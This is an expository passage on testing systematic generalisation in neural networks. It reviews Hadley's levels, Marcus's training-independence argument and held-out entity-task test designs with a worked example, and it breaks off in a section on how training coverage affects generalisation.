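# Testing whether neural networks generalise systematically to entities only partly seen in training

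## Systematic generalisation and its degrees

Systematic generalisation means applying a familiar rule to a familiar thing when training never paired the two. Suppose a neural network can answer eight kinds of question about several hundred people, all of which depend on the person's year of birth, such as the year itself, the decade, the age the person reached in 2000, and whether the year was a leap year. Training then introduces a new person, Nora Velt. The network learns that she was born in 1962, but it never trains on the other seven kinds of question about her.

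If it answers the other seven kinds correctly anyway, it has learned each of them as a rule that works on a birth year, whoever the year belongs to, and it has stored Nora's year where those rules can use it. If it fails, one possibility is that it never had the rules, and learned the decades and ages of all those other people as so many separate facts. Another is that it has the rules but cannot bring Nora's year to them. (The seven answers do have to follow from the first. No amount of systematicity would give a network Nora's favourite colour.)

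Nora is an *entity*, a named thing that training examples mention. Each kind of question is a *task*. Each of the seven untrained pairings of Nora with a task is a *held-out combination*, meaning that Nora and the task both appear in training, but never together.

### The models and their scores

Researchers run most of these tests on sequence models, which take in a string of symbols and predict the next symbol or produce a whole string in reply. The symbols are tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a rare surname may be split into two or three. For each token the network keeps an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in later calculations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the string with information from other positions, then applies the same small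 network at each position. The embeddings and the numbers inside the layers are the network's weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them to make the correct answers more likely.

A network may be pretrained on a very large body of general text, then fine-tuned on a smaller set chosen for a particular purpose. Small experimental models often skip pretraining and learn from artificial data alone. In both cases, the experimenter splits the examples into a training set and a test set and scores the network on the test set, usually by exact-match accuracy, the share of test questions for which every token of the output is correct.

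A network's random starting weights depend on the random seed, the value that initialises the number generator. Careful experimenters repeat the training with several seeds because the result can change. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on 100 of 104 possible facts about kinship, such as who is whose mother. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) recounts that the network got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another, with the same training facts but different starting weights.

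### Systematicity and its neighbours

The idea of systematicity comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. They defined it as a link between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, also understands "Mary loves John". Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, put the definition in symbols: a person who can understand *aRb*, where *a* and *b* are objects and *R* is a relation, is necessarily able to understand *bRa*. By contrast, a tourist can memorise one line of a phrase book and have no idea how to say the next.

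Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two sentences have the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning to both. They inferred that mental representations must also have parts, and that a network without structured representations could not be a model of the mind. Their claim was about representations, whereas most tests of networks measure behaviour.

Systematicity is closely related to compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they are combined. Compositionality is a property of a language or a system of representations, while systematicity is a property of whoever uses it. A learner can therefore memorise whole expressions from a fully compositional language without learning to recombine their parts. One definition with wide support among language-technology researchers counts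 a model's behaviour as compositional if the model handles the whole correctly whenever it handles the parts correctly. Vegner and colleagues object that this definition ignores the training data. Unless one knows in which contexts each part occurred during training, one cannot tell whether a correct answer involved recombination.

Productivity is the ability to handle longer and longer inputs, and ordinary generalisation is success on new examples from the same source as the training data. The same kind of model can perform very differently on these two and on systematic generalisation. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality Decomposed*, built an artificial task in which a model must output the result of applying nested commands, such as reverse, swap or append, to strings of letters. They generated about 100,000 examples, used 85% for training, and averaged results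 over three runs. A transformer got 92% of ordinary test inputs exactly right.

To test systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues picked four pairs of commands and removed from training every input that contained both members of a pair. Each command still appeared in training, but every test input contained at least one of the missing pairs. The transformer's accuracy was 72%. To test productivity, they trained on inputs with up to eight commands and tested on inputs with nine or more, and the transformer's accuracy fell to 50%. The recurrent and convolutional networks did worse on all three tests. The gap between the transformer's 92% on the ordinary test and its 72% on systematicity surprised the researchers, because they had designed the task so that a high ordinary score should already require recombination.

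### Hadley's three levels

Leaving out pairs of commands is a fairly mild way to make a test input new. The computer scientist Robert Hadley proposed grading systematicity by how new the test sentence is relative to the training set. *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) distinguished weak, quasi- and strong systematicity, and a 1994 paper restated these levels in the form that most later work uses. Small training sets are enough to show how the levels differ.

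| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | The combination only; every name has already been both lover and loved |
| Quasi- | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Bob knows that Tom saw Jane. | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. | Mary inside an embedded clause, and Tom as the object of one |
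| Strong | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. Jim loves Sue. | Sue loves John. | Sue as a subject, in any kind of sentence |

A weakly systematic network needs to have seen every word in every position that the word can legally take. A quasi-systematic network can also process a sentence inside a sentence, but only if each embedded word appeared in the same grammatical position in some simple training sentence. For example, it can handle Tom as the object of an embedded clause only if training included a simple sentence such as "Jane saw Tom". A strongly systematic network can process words in grammatical positions where they never appeared in training. Hadley's 1992 definition required this only for simple sentences. The 1994 version also requires it for embedded sentences, so the network should process "Bob knows that Sue loves John" even if Sue was never a subject in training.

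In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) state the strong level so that it also requires a significant fraction of the possible pairings of words with positions to be missing from training. They reason that people learn grammar from very incomplete data. Holding out one name from an otherwise complete corpus would not meet this requirement.

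Hadley believed that people reach the strong level early, and illustrated this with a story about a girl at the zoo. She hears "this is an otter" and soon remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, though she has never heard the word as a subject. Marcus cites an experiment close to this story, a 1993 study by Tomasello and Olguin in which children under 23 months heard a nonsense noun only as a subject and could then use it as an object.

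The levels are most useful for reassessing results that look stronger than they are. For example, St. John and McClelland trained a network to assign roles such as agent and patient to the words of simple sentences. Ten nouns, ten verbs, and active and passive forms gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 and got 97% of the other 250 right. Hadley calculated that any given noun fills any given position in a tenth of all sentences, or 200. Training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set, which would almost never happen in a random split. The network had therefore almost certainly seen every word in every position, so its 97% score is evidence only of weak systematicity.

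The same reasoning applies to SCAN, a much larger artificial dataset of 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each of which translates into a sequence of actions. Vegner and colleagues suspect that its random split tests only the weak level, even when 98% of the data is withheld from training, because the remaining 2% probably still shows every command in every position. The level of a test depends on which pairings are missing from training, and withholding sentences at random creates few such gaps, even when most of them are withheld.

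### Can a network leave its training space?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, tried to prove that the standard networks of the 1990s could not achieve the kind of generalisation that Hadley had found missing. He described each input as a list of features that are either on or off. The *training space* is every input that can be assembled from feature values that occurred in training, whether or not the full combination occurred. An input with a value that never occurred lies outside it. Marcus claimed that these networks can often generalise within the training space, but that there is a large class of rules they cannot extend beyond it.

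The simplest such rule is copying. Marcus trained a network with ten inputs and ten outputs to reproduce ten-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. When tested on the odd number made of ten 1s, the network returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of examples made no difference. In an informal trial of a shorter version, adults consistently copied the final 1. A second experiment used a network that predicts the next word. After "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", people complete "a blicket is a …" with "blicket". The network instead produced a familiar flower or nothing definite, depending on its starting weights.

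The explanation lies in back-propagation, the usual procedure for adjusting weights. For the connection from unit $a$ to output unit $j$, the change on each example is

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta \,(t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1 - o_j)\,x_a$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t_j$ the correct value for output $j$, $o_j$ the value the network produced, and $x_a$ the activity of unit $a$. If $a$ is an input unit that stays at zero throughout training, the product is zero every time, and its connections keep their random starting values. Marcus called this input independence. The formula also contains no term for any other output unit, so whatever the network learns about producing the ninth digit does not reach the connections that feed the tenth. That is output independence, and the two together make up *training independence*. The output units do share hidden units, through which they can influence one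 another a little, but Marcus argued that this is not enough. More examples of the same kind would not help either: train the word predictor on "an X is an X" for 999 words and it still fails on the thousandth.

Every training example ended in 0, so a network that continues to answer 0 fits the data perfectly, and Marcus did not call this a mistake. People, however, draw a different conclusion from the same examples.

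The proof depends on each feature having its own connections. Marcus pointed out that it doesn't cover a network that represents a whole quantity by the activity of a single unit. Such a network can generalise copying because it has only one connection to learn. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) makes the related point that whether an algorithm can distinguish two inputs made of symbols absent from training depends on how the inputs are encoded and on the training procedure.

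Mitchell and Bowers (2021) used this opening to reply directly in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They gave the five-digit copying task to two networks without hidden layers. One was an ordinary network, in which every connection has its own weight. The other was convolutional, a type common in image recognition, which applies one small set of weights at every position. Training the convolutional network to copy the second digit therefore changes the same weights that copy the fifth. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly and the convolutional one copied all of them.

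Their second task was to tell word patterns like "ga ti ga" from patterns like "ga ti ti", with test words that never occurred in training. Here they shared the weights across words instead of positions. The ordinary network scored 45%, about chance, and the one with shared weights scored 100%.

So training independence holds for networks with separate weights but not for neural networks in general. In both experiments, however, Mitchell and Bowers worked out beforehand which things the network should treat alike, positions in one task and words in the other, and built that into the wiring. Neither experiment shows that a network would learn by itself which things to treat alike.

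A transformer falls somewhere in between. Its layers use the same weights at every position, so a familiar word in an unfamiliar position does not pose the same problem as Marcus's last digit. But each token has its own embedding, so a name that never occurs in training keeps its random initial input embedding, which contains no learned information for the layers to use.

### Entities seen in some roles only

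Neither the proof nor the reply settles the case of Nora Velt, who occurs in training but only in one kind of question. Hinton's family-tree test was at the easy end, because the network had to infer missing facts about people after it had learned many other facts about them. At the hard end is a person who never occurs in training. In the cases between, training has changed the entity's weights, but perhaps not in the way the untrained tasks need.

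Marcus built a small version of this middle case, described in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. The network took four binary digits as input, and a switch set whether it had to copy them or invert them, swapping 0s and 1s. It trained on inversion with all sixteen possible inputs, but on copying only with inputs whose fourth digit was 0. It then failed to copy 1111, although it had often seen a 1 in fourth place while training on inversion. Similarly, training the word predictor on "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not lead it to complete "a blicket is a …" correctly.

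Partial experience can even make a network worse at the combination it has not seen. Marcus trained a word predictor on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets …", with an unseen verb. It predicted Mary and Susan about equally. After Marcus trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, it became less likely to predict Mary as the next word. Hearing "John blickets Susan" gives a person no reason to find "John blickets Mary" less acceptable. The network's earlier success came from the resemblance of "John blickets" to "John loves" rather than from a grasp of what a verb does.

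These were tiny networks without the shared layers of a transformer, so their failures do not necessarily carry over to transformers. Training a transformer on "Nora Velt was born in 1962" changes both Nora's embedding and layers used for every other question, so the zero in Marcus's formula no longer arises. But sharing layers does not guarantee that training on the birth-year question stores 1962 where the network can use it to answer the decade question. The training objective does not require this, since a network can answer every training question without it, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

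## The test design: tasks crossed with entities

We can learn little from one question about Nora Velt. If the network gets the decade of her birth wrong, it may never have learned her birth year, it may be bad at decades in general, or the error may be due to chance in that training run. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter needs many entities and many tasks, and must control which pairings the network trains on.

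A table keeps track of those decisions. It has a row for every entity and a column for every task, so each cell is one question with one correct answer, such as Nora's decade. The experimenter builds the test in four steps:

1. Give every entity one fact that all the tasks depend on (in Nora's case, the birth year) and train the network on a plain statement of it.
2. Pick a large share of the entities as *anchors* and train the network on nearly all the cells in their rows. The network can learn the tasks from these.
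3. For the remaining entities, the *targets*, train the network on few cells or none.
4. After training, ask the questions in the blank cells.

The smallest table of this kind has two columns. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five pretrained language models on fictitious people. One column held a fact about each person, such as the city they live in, and the other held a fact that goes with it, such as the language they speak. The models trained on everyone's city but on the languages of only 20% of the people, and were tested on the languages of the other 80%. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used the same layout with 100,000 invented people. The training data included everyone's biography, but it included questions derived from the biographies, such as whether the person was born in an even month, for only some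 of the people. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) applies the layout to questions that combine several facts.

In these experiments, training includes statements about each test entity but no derived questions about it. An experimenter could instead fill a quarter or three-quarters of an entity's row in the table, to see how much training the entity needs before the network generalises the remaining tasks to it.

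Combinations have to be held out of training deliberately, because a random split leaves so few unseen. *From Sound to Sense* (2026), which studies networks that locate an object in an aerial or satellite image from a spoken description, found that 277 of the 278 pairings of an attribute with a category (such as "blue ship") in a standard test set also occurred in training. Its replacement split holds out whole pairings, while ensuring that each attribute and each category loses at most three pairings and keeps at least two.

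### What a held-out cell must satisfy

The answer to each test question has to follow from the training data. Many synthetic datasets are designed not to meet this condition. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), each invented person has six attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer, and none can be derived from the others. This is ideal for studying memory, but withholding an attribute from training would not test generalisation, because the model would have no way to infer it.

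Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) made the condition precise in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a problem as a tree of functions, in which each function works on the results of those below it. Their reference learner only memorises. It stores each function's output for every input seen in training, and it answers a new question by chaining the stored entries. A split between training and test is fair if this learner gets the whole task right, which it will if the training data include every input that each function can receive.

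Their smallest example uses eight logical formulas. Each is an implication with true (T) or false (F) on both sides, and the right side carries either a NOT or an operator that does nothing. After training on T ⇒ F, T ⇒ NOT F, F ⇒ NOT T and F ⇒ T, the memorising learner can work out the other four. The training formulas include NOT and the do-nothing operator applied to both truth values, and implication applied to all four pairs of values. By the same standard, Geiger and colleagues judged some published tests unfair. One required networks to recognise De Morgan's laws, the rules for moving a NOT inside an AND or an OR, without any exposure to them in training.

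In a table of entities, the functions are the tasks and the inputs are the values of the underlying fact. The condition then requires that, for each target's birth year, training shows every task applied to that year on another entity's row. This is stricter than some tasks need. Someone who has sorted 45 of 50 numbers into odd and even does not need to see the other five. But if a task assigns each year an arbitrary colour, the only way to learn a year's colour is to see it on another row. Meeting the condition for all tasks rules out missing data as the explanation for a failure.

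The test should also require models to learn the rule from the training set. Pretrained models already know that people in Paris speak French, so they could name the right language without learning anything from the 20% of people whose language they trained on. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a version that paired cities with the wrong languages, for example Paris with Japanese. They had each model rank ten candidates by probability and measured the average position of the right answer, with 0 for first place. All five models scored between 0 and 0.13 on the real pairings. On the altered ones they scored between 0.19 and 4.55, and a random ordering would score about 4.5. The scores on the altered pairings are the better measure of what the models generalised from the training examples.

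Each question also needs exactly one right answer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* discards comparison questions in which the two values tie.

The network has to know the entity's fact and has to have had enough examples of the task. Including the text in training guarantees neither. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a network trained on one biography per person, always with the sentences in the same order. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered direct questions about the other half correctly only 9.7% of the time. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, the figure was over 96%. They ran their derived questions only on networks that had succeeded at direct questions, which recalled birth dates almost perfectly. After training on the even-month question for 10,000 people, such a network answered it correctly for 76% of new people,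 where guessing gives 50%. Since it knew nearly all the dates, its errors must come from how it used them.

Partial recall can also be easy to miss. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone. The dates in its training text started with the month and day, and it had to write those out before it could give the year. Using facts that fit in one token avoids this problem.

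**The test questions must be no harder than the trained ones.** *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests 21 kinds of generalisation in networks that translate English sentences into logical formulas. Most of them put a familiar word in a new role or construction. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. In two of the 21, however, the test sentences nest clauses or phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, while training stops at 2, so a network may fail them because of depth alone.

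Training and test outputs can differ in length even when nobody intends them to. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) set out two principles for a good split in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Every part in the test should occur about as often in training, and the combinations of parts should differ as much as possible. They applied these principles to about 240,000 questions, mostly about films, people and companies. In their three splits, the ratio of output lengths between training and test was between 0.73 and 0.84, compared with almost exactly 1 in a random split.

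Systematicity can be tested without making test items longer than those in training, although some researchers have treated longer items as the natural test. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) show this in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* They trained transformers to find the moves that turn one grid of digits into another, with solutions of up to nine moves. The largest model solved 80% of an ordinary test set, but only 54% of the puzzles with five to eight moves in a special set built around moves that interact and cancel each other out. These puzzles were within the trained lengths, so length cannot explain the drop, but the interacting moves may make them inherently harder.

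### Leaving out one pattern at a time

*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) presents a way to hold difficulty constant. The networks read a logical formula and must output values for its variables that make it true. For example, *a* = 0, *b* = 1 is a correct answer for "not *a*, and (*b* or *c*)". The formulas use up to five variables and five operators: NOT, AND, OR, XOR (true when its two sides differ) and IFF (true when they agree).

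The researchers made seven versions of a set of 800,000 training formulas, each missing one pattern. Four versions never applied NOT directly to an AND, an OR, an XOR or the variable *b*, respectively. The other three left out AND with a negated left side, AND applied to an XOR, and IFF applied to something negated. In the table, operators correspond to tasks and their operands to entities, so each version leaves one cell empty.

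Logic offers several ways to write the same thing, and the researchers used this to keep the difficulty constant. By De Morgan's laws, for example, "not (*A* or *B*)" is true in exactly the same cases as "(not *A*) and (not *B*)". For four of the patterns, they rewrote each training formula that contained the pattern into an equivalent one without it. The training set kept its size and its answers, so the held-out formulas have the same kinds of answer as the trained ones, no longer and no harder to guess. For the other three patterns, they deleted the formulas that contained them, which shrank the training set considerably because those patterns occurred in 26% to 49% of the data.

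They also corrected an accidental imbalance in the original dataset, where the right-hand parts of formulas tended to be about twice as long as the left-hand parts. A transformer trained on that data scored 94.5% on ordinary test formulas but 56.6% on their mirror images, which mean the same thing. They fixed this by flipping half of the parts at random. Without this change, a network might have failed on a held-out pattern only because the formula was longer on the left.

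Finally, they built a test set of 8,301 short formulas from templates. In a long random formula that starts with OR, a network can satisfy one half and ignore the other, so it may answer correctly without handling the held-out pattern. The templates include formulas in which a correct answer requires handling that pattern. Networks that trained on every pattern scored at least 97.5% on this test set, compared with 26% for guessing.

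The transformers generalised well across four of the seven gaps. For example, they handled a negated *b* even though training had applied NOT only to the other four variables. But when training never applied NOT to an AND, an OR or an XOR, accuracy fell steeply on formulas with the missing pattern and did not change on the others. Without NOT-over-OR in training, neither the transformers nor the two other architectures in the study could solve even "not (*a* or *b*)". The transformers often gave the answer they would have given without the NOT.

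The design makes these failures hard to explain away. All three occurred with full-size rewritten training sets, so a lack of data did not cause them, and the transformers mostly managed the patterns whose training sets had shrunk. The fairness condition also holds, since NOT appeared in training on both true and false inputs. The main limits are that Langedijk and colleagues specify only "at least two" seeds for each setting, and that one blank cell is far from the large share of missing pairings that Wold and colleagues ask for in a strong test.

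### A worked example with 200 entities

The following design is invented for illustration, but it meets all the conditions above and has many more blanks. There are 200 entities with made-up names. Each has a code from 1 to 50, and four entities share each code. Training states every code in several wordings. Eight tasks depend on the code and on nothing else:

| | Task | Answer for code 23 | Possible answers | Right by guessing |
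|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd or even | odd | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | Remainder after dividing by 5 | 3 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | Block of ten | 21–30 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | Last digit | 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | Next code (1 follows 50) | 24 | 50 | 2% |
| 6 | 51 minus the code | 28 | 50 | 2% |
| 7 | Colour, from an arbitrary fixed list | green | 10 | 10% |
| 8 | Twice the code | 46 | 50 | 2% |

Of the entities, 120 are anchors, and the network trains on seven tasks for each. The other 80 are targets, in five groups of 16 that get zero, one, two, four and six tasks. Here are seven of the 200 rows, with ● for a trained cell and ○ for a held-out one:

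| Entity | Code | Role | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besk | 23 | anchor | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● |
| Olum | 23 | anchor | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Jarn | 8 | target, 0 tasks | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Tovin | 23 | target, 1 task | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| Pell | 41 | target, 2 tasks | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
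| Sura | 12 | target, 4 tasks | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| Wend | 30 | target, 6 tasks | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |

Tovin's colour is held out, but training includes the facts that Tovin's code is 23 and that Besk and Olum, whose code is also 23, are green. A learner that only memorises and chains facts could therefore work out that Tovin is green. The same has to hold for every blank. Twenty of the codes have three anchors and one target, and the other thirty have two of each. Anchors that share a code must skip different tasks, as Besk and Olum do, so that each of the 400 pairings of a task with a code occurs somewhere in training.

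The tasks also rotate, as if arranged in a circle. In the four-task group, the first target trains on tasks 1 to 4, the second on tasks 2 to 5, and so on, so the 16 targets go round the circle exactly twice. The task that each anchor skips rotates in the same way, so 15 anchors skip each task. Without rotation, differences between groups could come from which tasks were left blank. For example, if odd-or-even were blank more often for the targets with no tasks, that group would score well because half of all guesses on odd-or-even are right.

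| Group | Entities | Tasks trained, each | Trained cells | Held-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 120 | 7 | 840 | 120 |
| Targets | 16 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Targets | 16 | 1 | 16 | 112 |
| Targets | 16 | 2 | 32 | 96 |
| Targets | 16 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Targets | 16 | 6 | 96 | 32 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **1,048** | **552** |

Every task has 131 trained cells and 69 held-out cells, of which 15 belong to anchors and 54 to targets. Across all tasks, 432 of the 552 held-out cells belong to targets. The codes also need to be spread across the groups so that no group gets easier ones. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) took similar care with the artificial language in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, sorting its nouns and verbs into blocks with identical structure so that no block was harder to learn than another.

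### Controls

To check that the network knows the codes, the experimenter asks for all 200 directly, in a wording that differs from the training statements. Imperfect recall limits accuracy on the other tasks. If the network knows 90% of the codes and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is at most 95% on odd-or-even (90% plus half of the remaining 10%) and about 90% on twice the code. Allen-Zhu and Li made the same calculation for networks that wrote out the birth month before answering. The month was right 91% of the time, so they expected 95.5% accuracy on the even-month question, and they measured 94.2%.

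Testing the network on some names that never occur in training, and have no code, measures how well it can score by guessing. A network that knows the eight tasks should average 14.5% across them by guessing. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) included such a control in an experiment on 4,000 famous people, whose names were replaced with random strings. A fine-tuned model scored above zero even on strings it had never seen, because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers.

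In the same experiment, the training data for some strings included answers to several questions but never identified the person the string stood for. The model still did better on the remaining questions about these strings than on questions about unseen strings, so the answers carried information about the person. The same will happen in the worked example, where the answer to task 8 reveals Pell's code. Groups with more trained tasks therefore have more evidence of their codes as well as more practice, so practice alone may not explain a rise in accuracy across the groups.

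The results may depend on which cells are blank, because some combinations may be easy by accident. *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, 2025) addresses this by running two complementary splits, each of which trains on the combinations the other holds out. Its networks learn to map sentences about a tiny world to the situations they describe. One split leaves Charlie playing with the doll out of training, and the other leaves out Charlie playing with the ball.

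In the worked example, the second split can shift every entity's tasks four places round the circle. The four-task group then swaps all its trained and held-out cells. For anchors and the six-task group, every cell held out in the first split is trained in the second. For the one- and two-task groups, every trained cell becomes held out, though most of their held-out cells stay held out. The shift doesn't change the group with no tasks, so varying that group requires reassigning names to groups. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, attribute much of the inconsistency in earlier findings on transformers to reliance on a few ad hoc splits, often random ones.

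Results can depend on the seed. In *COGS*, the scores of five runs of the same network had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points on the new combinations, but barely varied on ordinary test sentences. A single run is even less reliable when the table is small. The six-task group has only 32 held-out cells, so one answer changes its score by 3 points. Running five seeds on each of two splits gives ten runs and 320 answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used 20 seeds and reassigned the entities to groups for each one, so that an unusual group of names could not distort the average.

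Experimenters usually decide when to stop training, and choose settings such as the learning rate, by accuracy on a validation set kept apart from the training data. If that set contains only ordinary examples, it can't show which network will do best on new combinations. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but averaged 16% to 35% on new combinations, so two networks with the same validation accuracy may differ widely on the new ones. Choosing by accuracy on the final test cells is worse, because the reported score may then be high partly by chance.

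*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of models that handle images, solves this with five sets, one for training and separate validation and test sets for both seen and unseen combinations. In the worked example, the 120 held-out anchor cells can serve as validation for unseen combinations, which leaves all 432 target cells untouched until the end. However, anchors are the easiest case, and the network that does best on them may not do best on targets with no tasks.

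There is some disagreement over whether the validation set should include items like those in the test. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) compares a plain validation set, drawn from the same source as the training data, with sets that add some test-like items. The network trains on the same examples either way. A good test score with an extended set shows that training can produce a network that generalises if someone uses test-like items to select it, whereas a good score with the plain set shows that ordinary training and selection can do so without that help. An experimenter can report both, provided they fix the choice of validation set before anyone looks at the targets.

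## How much of each entity the training covers

In the worked example, the groups of targets differ in how many tasks the network trains on for each entity, from none to six. This is only one way to measure how much training an entity gets. Suppose the network trains a thousand times on one question about Tovin, the last digit of the code, and once each on four different questions about Sura. Tovin then has more examples but fewer tasks. If Sura's name also comes at the end of every training question, as in "What is the last digit for Sura?", but at the start of every test question, as in "Sura's code is in which block of ten?", the four tasks may be of little use, because the name never came first in training.

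*Coverage* can mean three things: the number of examples that mention the entity, the number of different tasks or roles it appears in, and how closely its positions in training match those in the test. Adding more ordinary text about an entity tends to raise all three, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Several experiments have separated their effects.

### "Jump" and "turn left"

The best-known example is in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018), which introduced the SCAN dataset of commands and action sequences. In the training set, "jump" appeared only as a one-word command, which translates into the single action JUMP. Other verbs, such as "walk" and "run", appeared both alone and in every kind of longer command. The networks were then tested on longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". To make sure the networks learned the word, Lake and Baroni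 repeated the one-word command until it made up about 10% of the 100,000 training presentations.

They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks five times each. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformer and read a string one word at a time. The best version got 1.2% of the "jump" commands right. When they instead held out the longer commands with "turn left", the best version got 90.3% right.

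The networks had trained on "turn left" only by itself too, and just as often, so neither the number of examples nor the number of commands explains the gap. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of many other commands. "Walk left", for example, becomes LTURN WALK. JUMP occurs in the translation of one command only. The words "turn" and "left" also appear separately elsewhere, in commands such as "turn right" and "walk left", whereas "jump" appears nowhere else. A count of the examples that contain an entity can therefore understate its coverage, because the parts of its answers may get practice elsewhere. (The targets in the worked example are closer to "turn left" in this respect, since all their answers also occur on other rows.)

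Lake and Baroni then added a few longer "jump" commands to the training, using the version of the network that had done best on "jump". It got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. "Jump" and its longer commands together always made up 10% of training presentations, so the improvement came from seeing "jump" in more contexts rather than more often. Lake and Baroni still counted this against the networks, because someone who has grasped that "jump" is a verb like "walk" should not need dozens of examples to say what "jump twice" means.

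A smaller experiment on translation gave a similar result. The network was trained on 10,000 English–French sentence pairs plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with an invented French translation. It was then tested on eight new sentences, including "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy", and translated only one correctly. It also got one right with 100 copies, and none with ten or fewer. For the ordinary adjective "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in training, it got all eight right, though only one of those eight sentences was in the training data. Eight sentences are very few, but the network had clearly not memorised the answers for "tired".

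These were small recurrent networks from 2018. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) repeated the "jump" test with transformers of about a million weights. The transformers also failed almost completely when SCAN had only its original verbs, but not when other verbs were added to the training set.

### One exposure or a hundred

In COGS, which tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical formulas, the number of examples matters more than it did for "jump". The original training set contains only one example of each test word, such as a single sentence with a hedgehog as subject for "hedgehog". In a second version, Kim and Linzen raised the number of examples per word to 100. The transformer's average accuracy on new combinations rose from 35% to 63%. Accuracy rose from 16% to 50% for a bidirectional LSTM,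 a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions, and from 32% to 54% for an LSTM that reads only forwards.

The averages conceal large differences between the kinds of generalisation. These are some of the transformer's results:

| In training | In the test | 1 exposure | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common noun as subject only | As object | 31% | 86% |
| A common noun as a bare word with its meaning | As subject | 17% | 83% |
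| A verb as a bare word with its meaning | As an infinitive | 0% | 89% |
| "The cake on the plate" as object only | Such phrases as subject | 0% | 0% |
| Clauses nested up to 2 deep | Clauses nested 3 to 12 deep | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, all hundred sentences have the hedgehog as subject, so they still show it in a single role. The transformer improved greatly anyway, so for this kind of network more examples in the same role can be enough. The second row is more surprising because a bare word with its meaning can only be written one way, so the hundred exposures were presumably repetitions. Repetition seems to have taught the transformer to use such nouns as subjects, but both recurrent networks scored 0% after a hundred exposures, down from 2% and 3% after one. COGS contains about 400 nouns, while SCAN contains only a handful of verbs, so the COGS networks saw far more words used the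 way the test word should be.

The last two rows test a new arrangement of phrases rather than a new use of a word. COGS has no exposure examples for these cases, so the training data relevant to them were the same in both versions, and the zeros are not evidence about whether more coverage would help. Moisio and colleagues examined that question for the phrase test with their own version of COGS. Adding 60% more sentences of the same kinds, with the words swapped, left accuracy at about 2%. Adding other kinds of noun phrase raised it to 92%.

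### Changing the contexts and keeping the count

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated all three kinds of coverage in one design. They made up 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, and ten templates. Each template generates strings of 50 symbols, mostly filler, with a place for the fact's first symbol in the first half and a place for its partner in the second. In training, each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten templates, depending on the condition. Facts occurred about equally often in every condition, so only the number of templates changed. In the test, a small transformer received the first half of a string from a template it had never seen with that fact, and had to complete the second half with the right partner.

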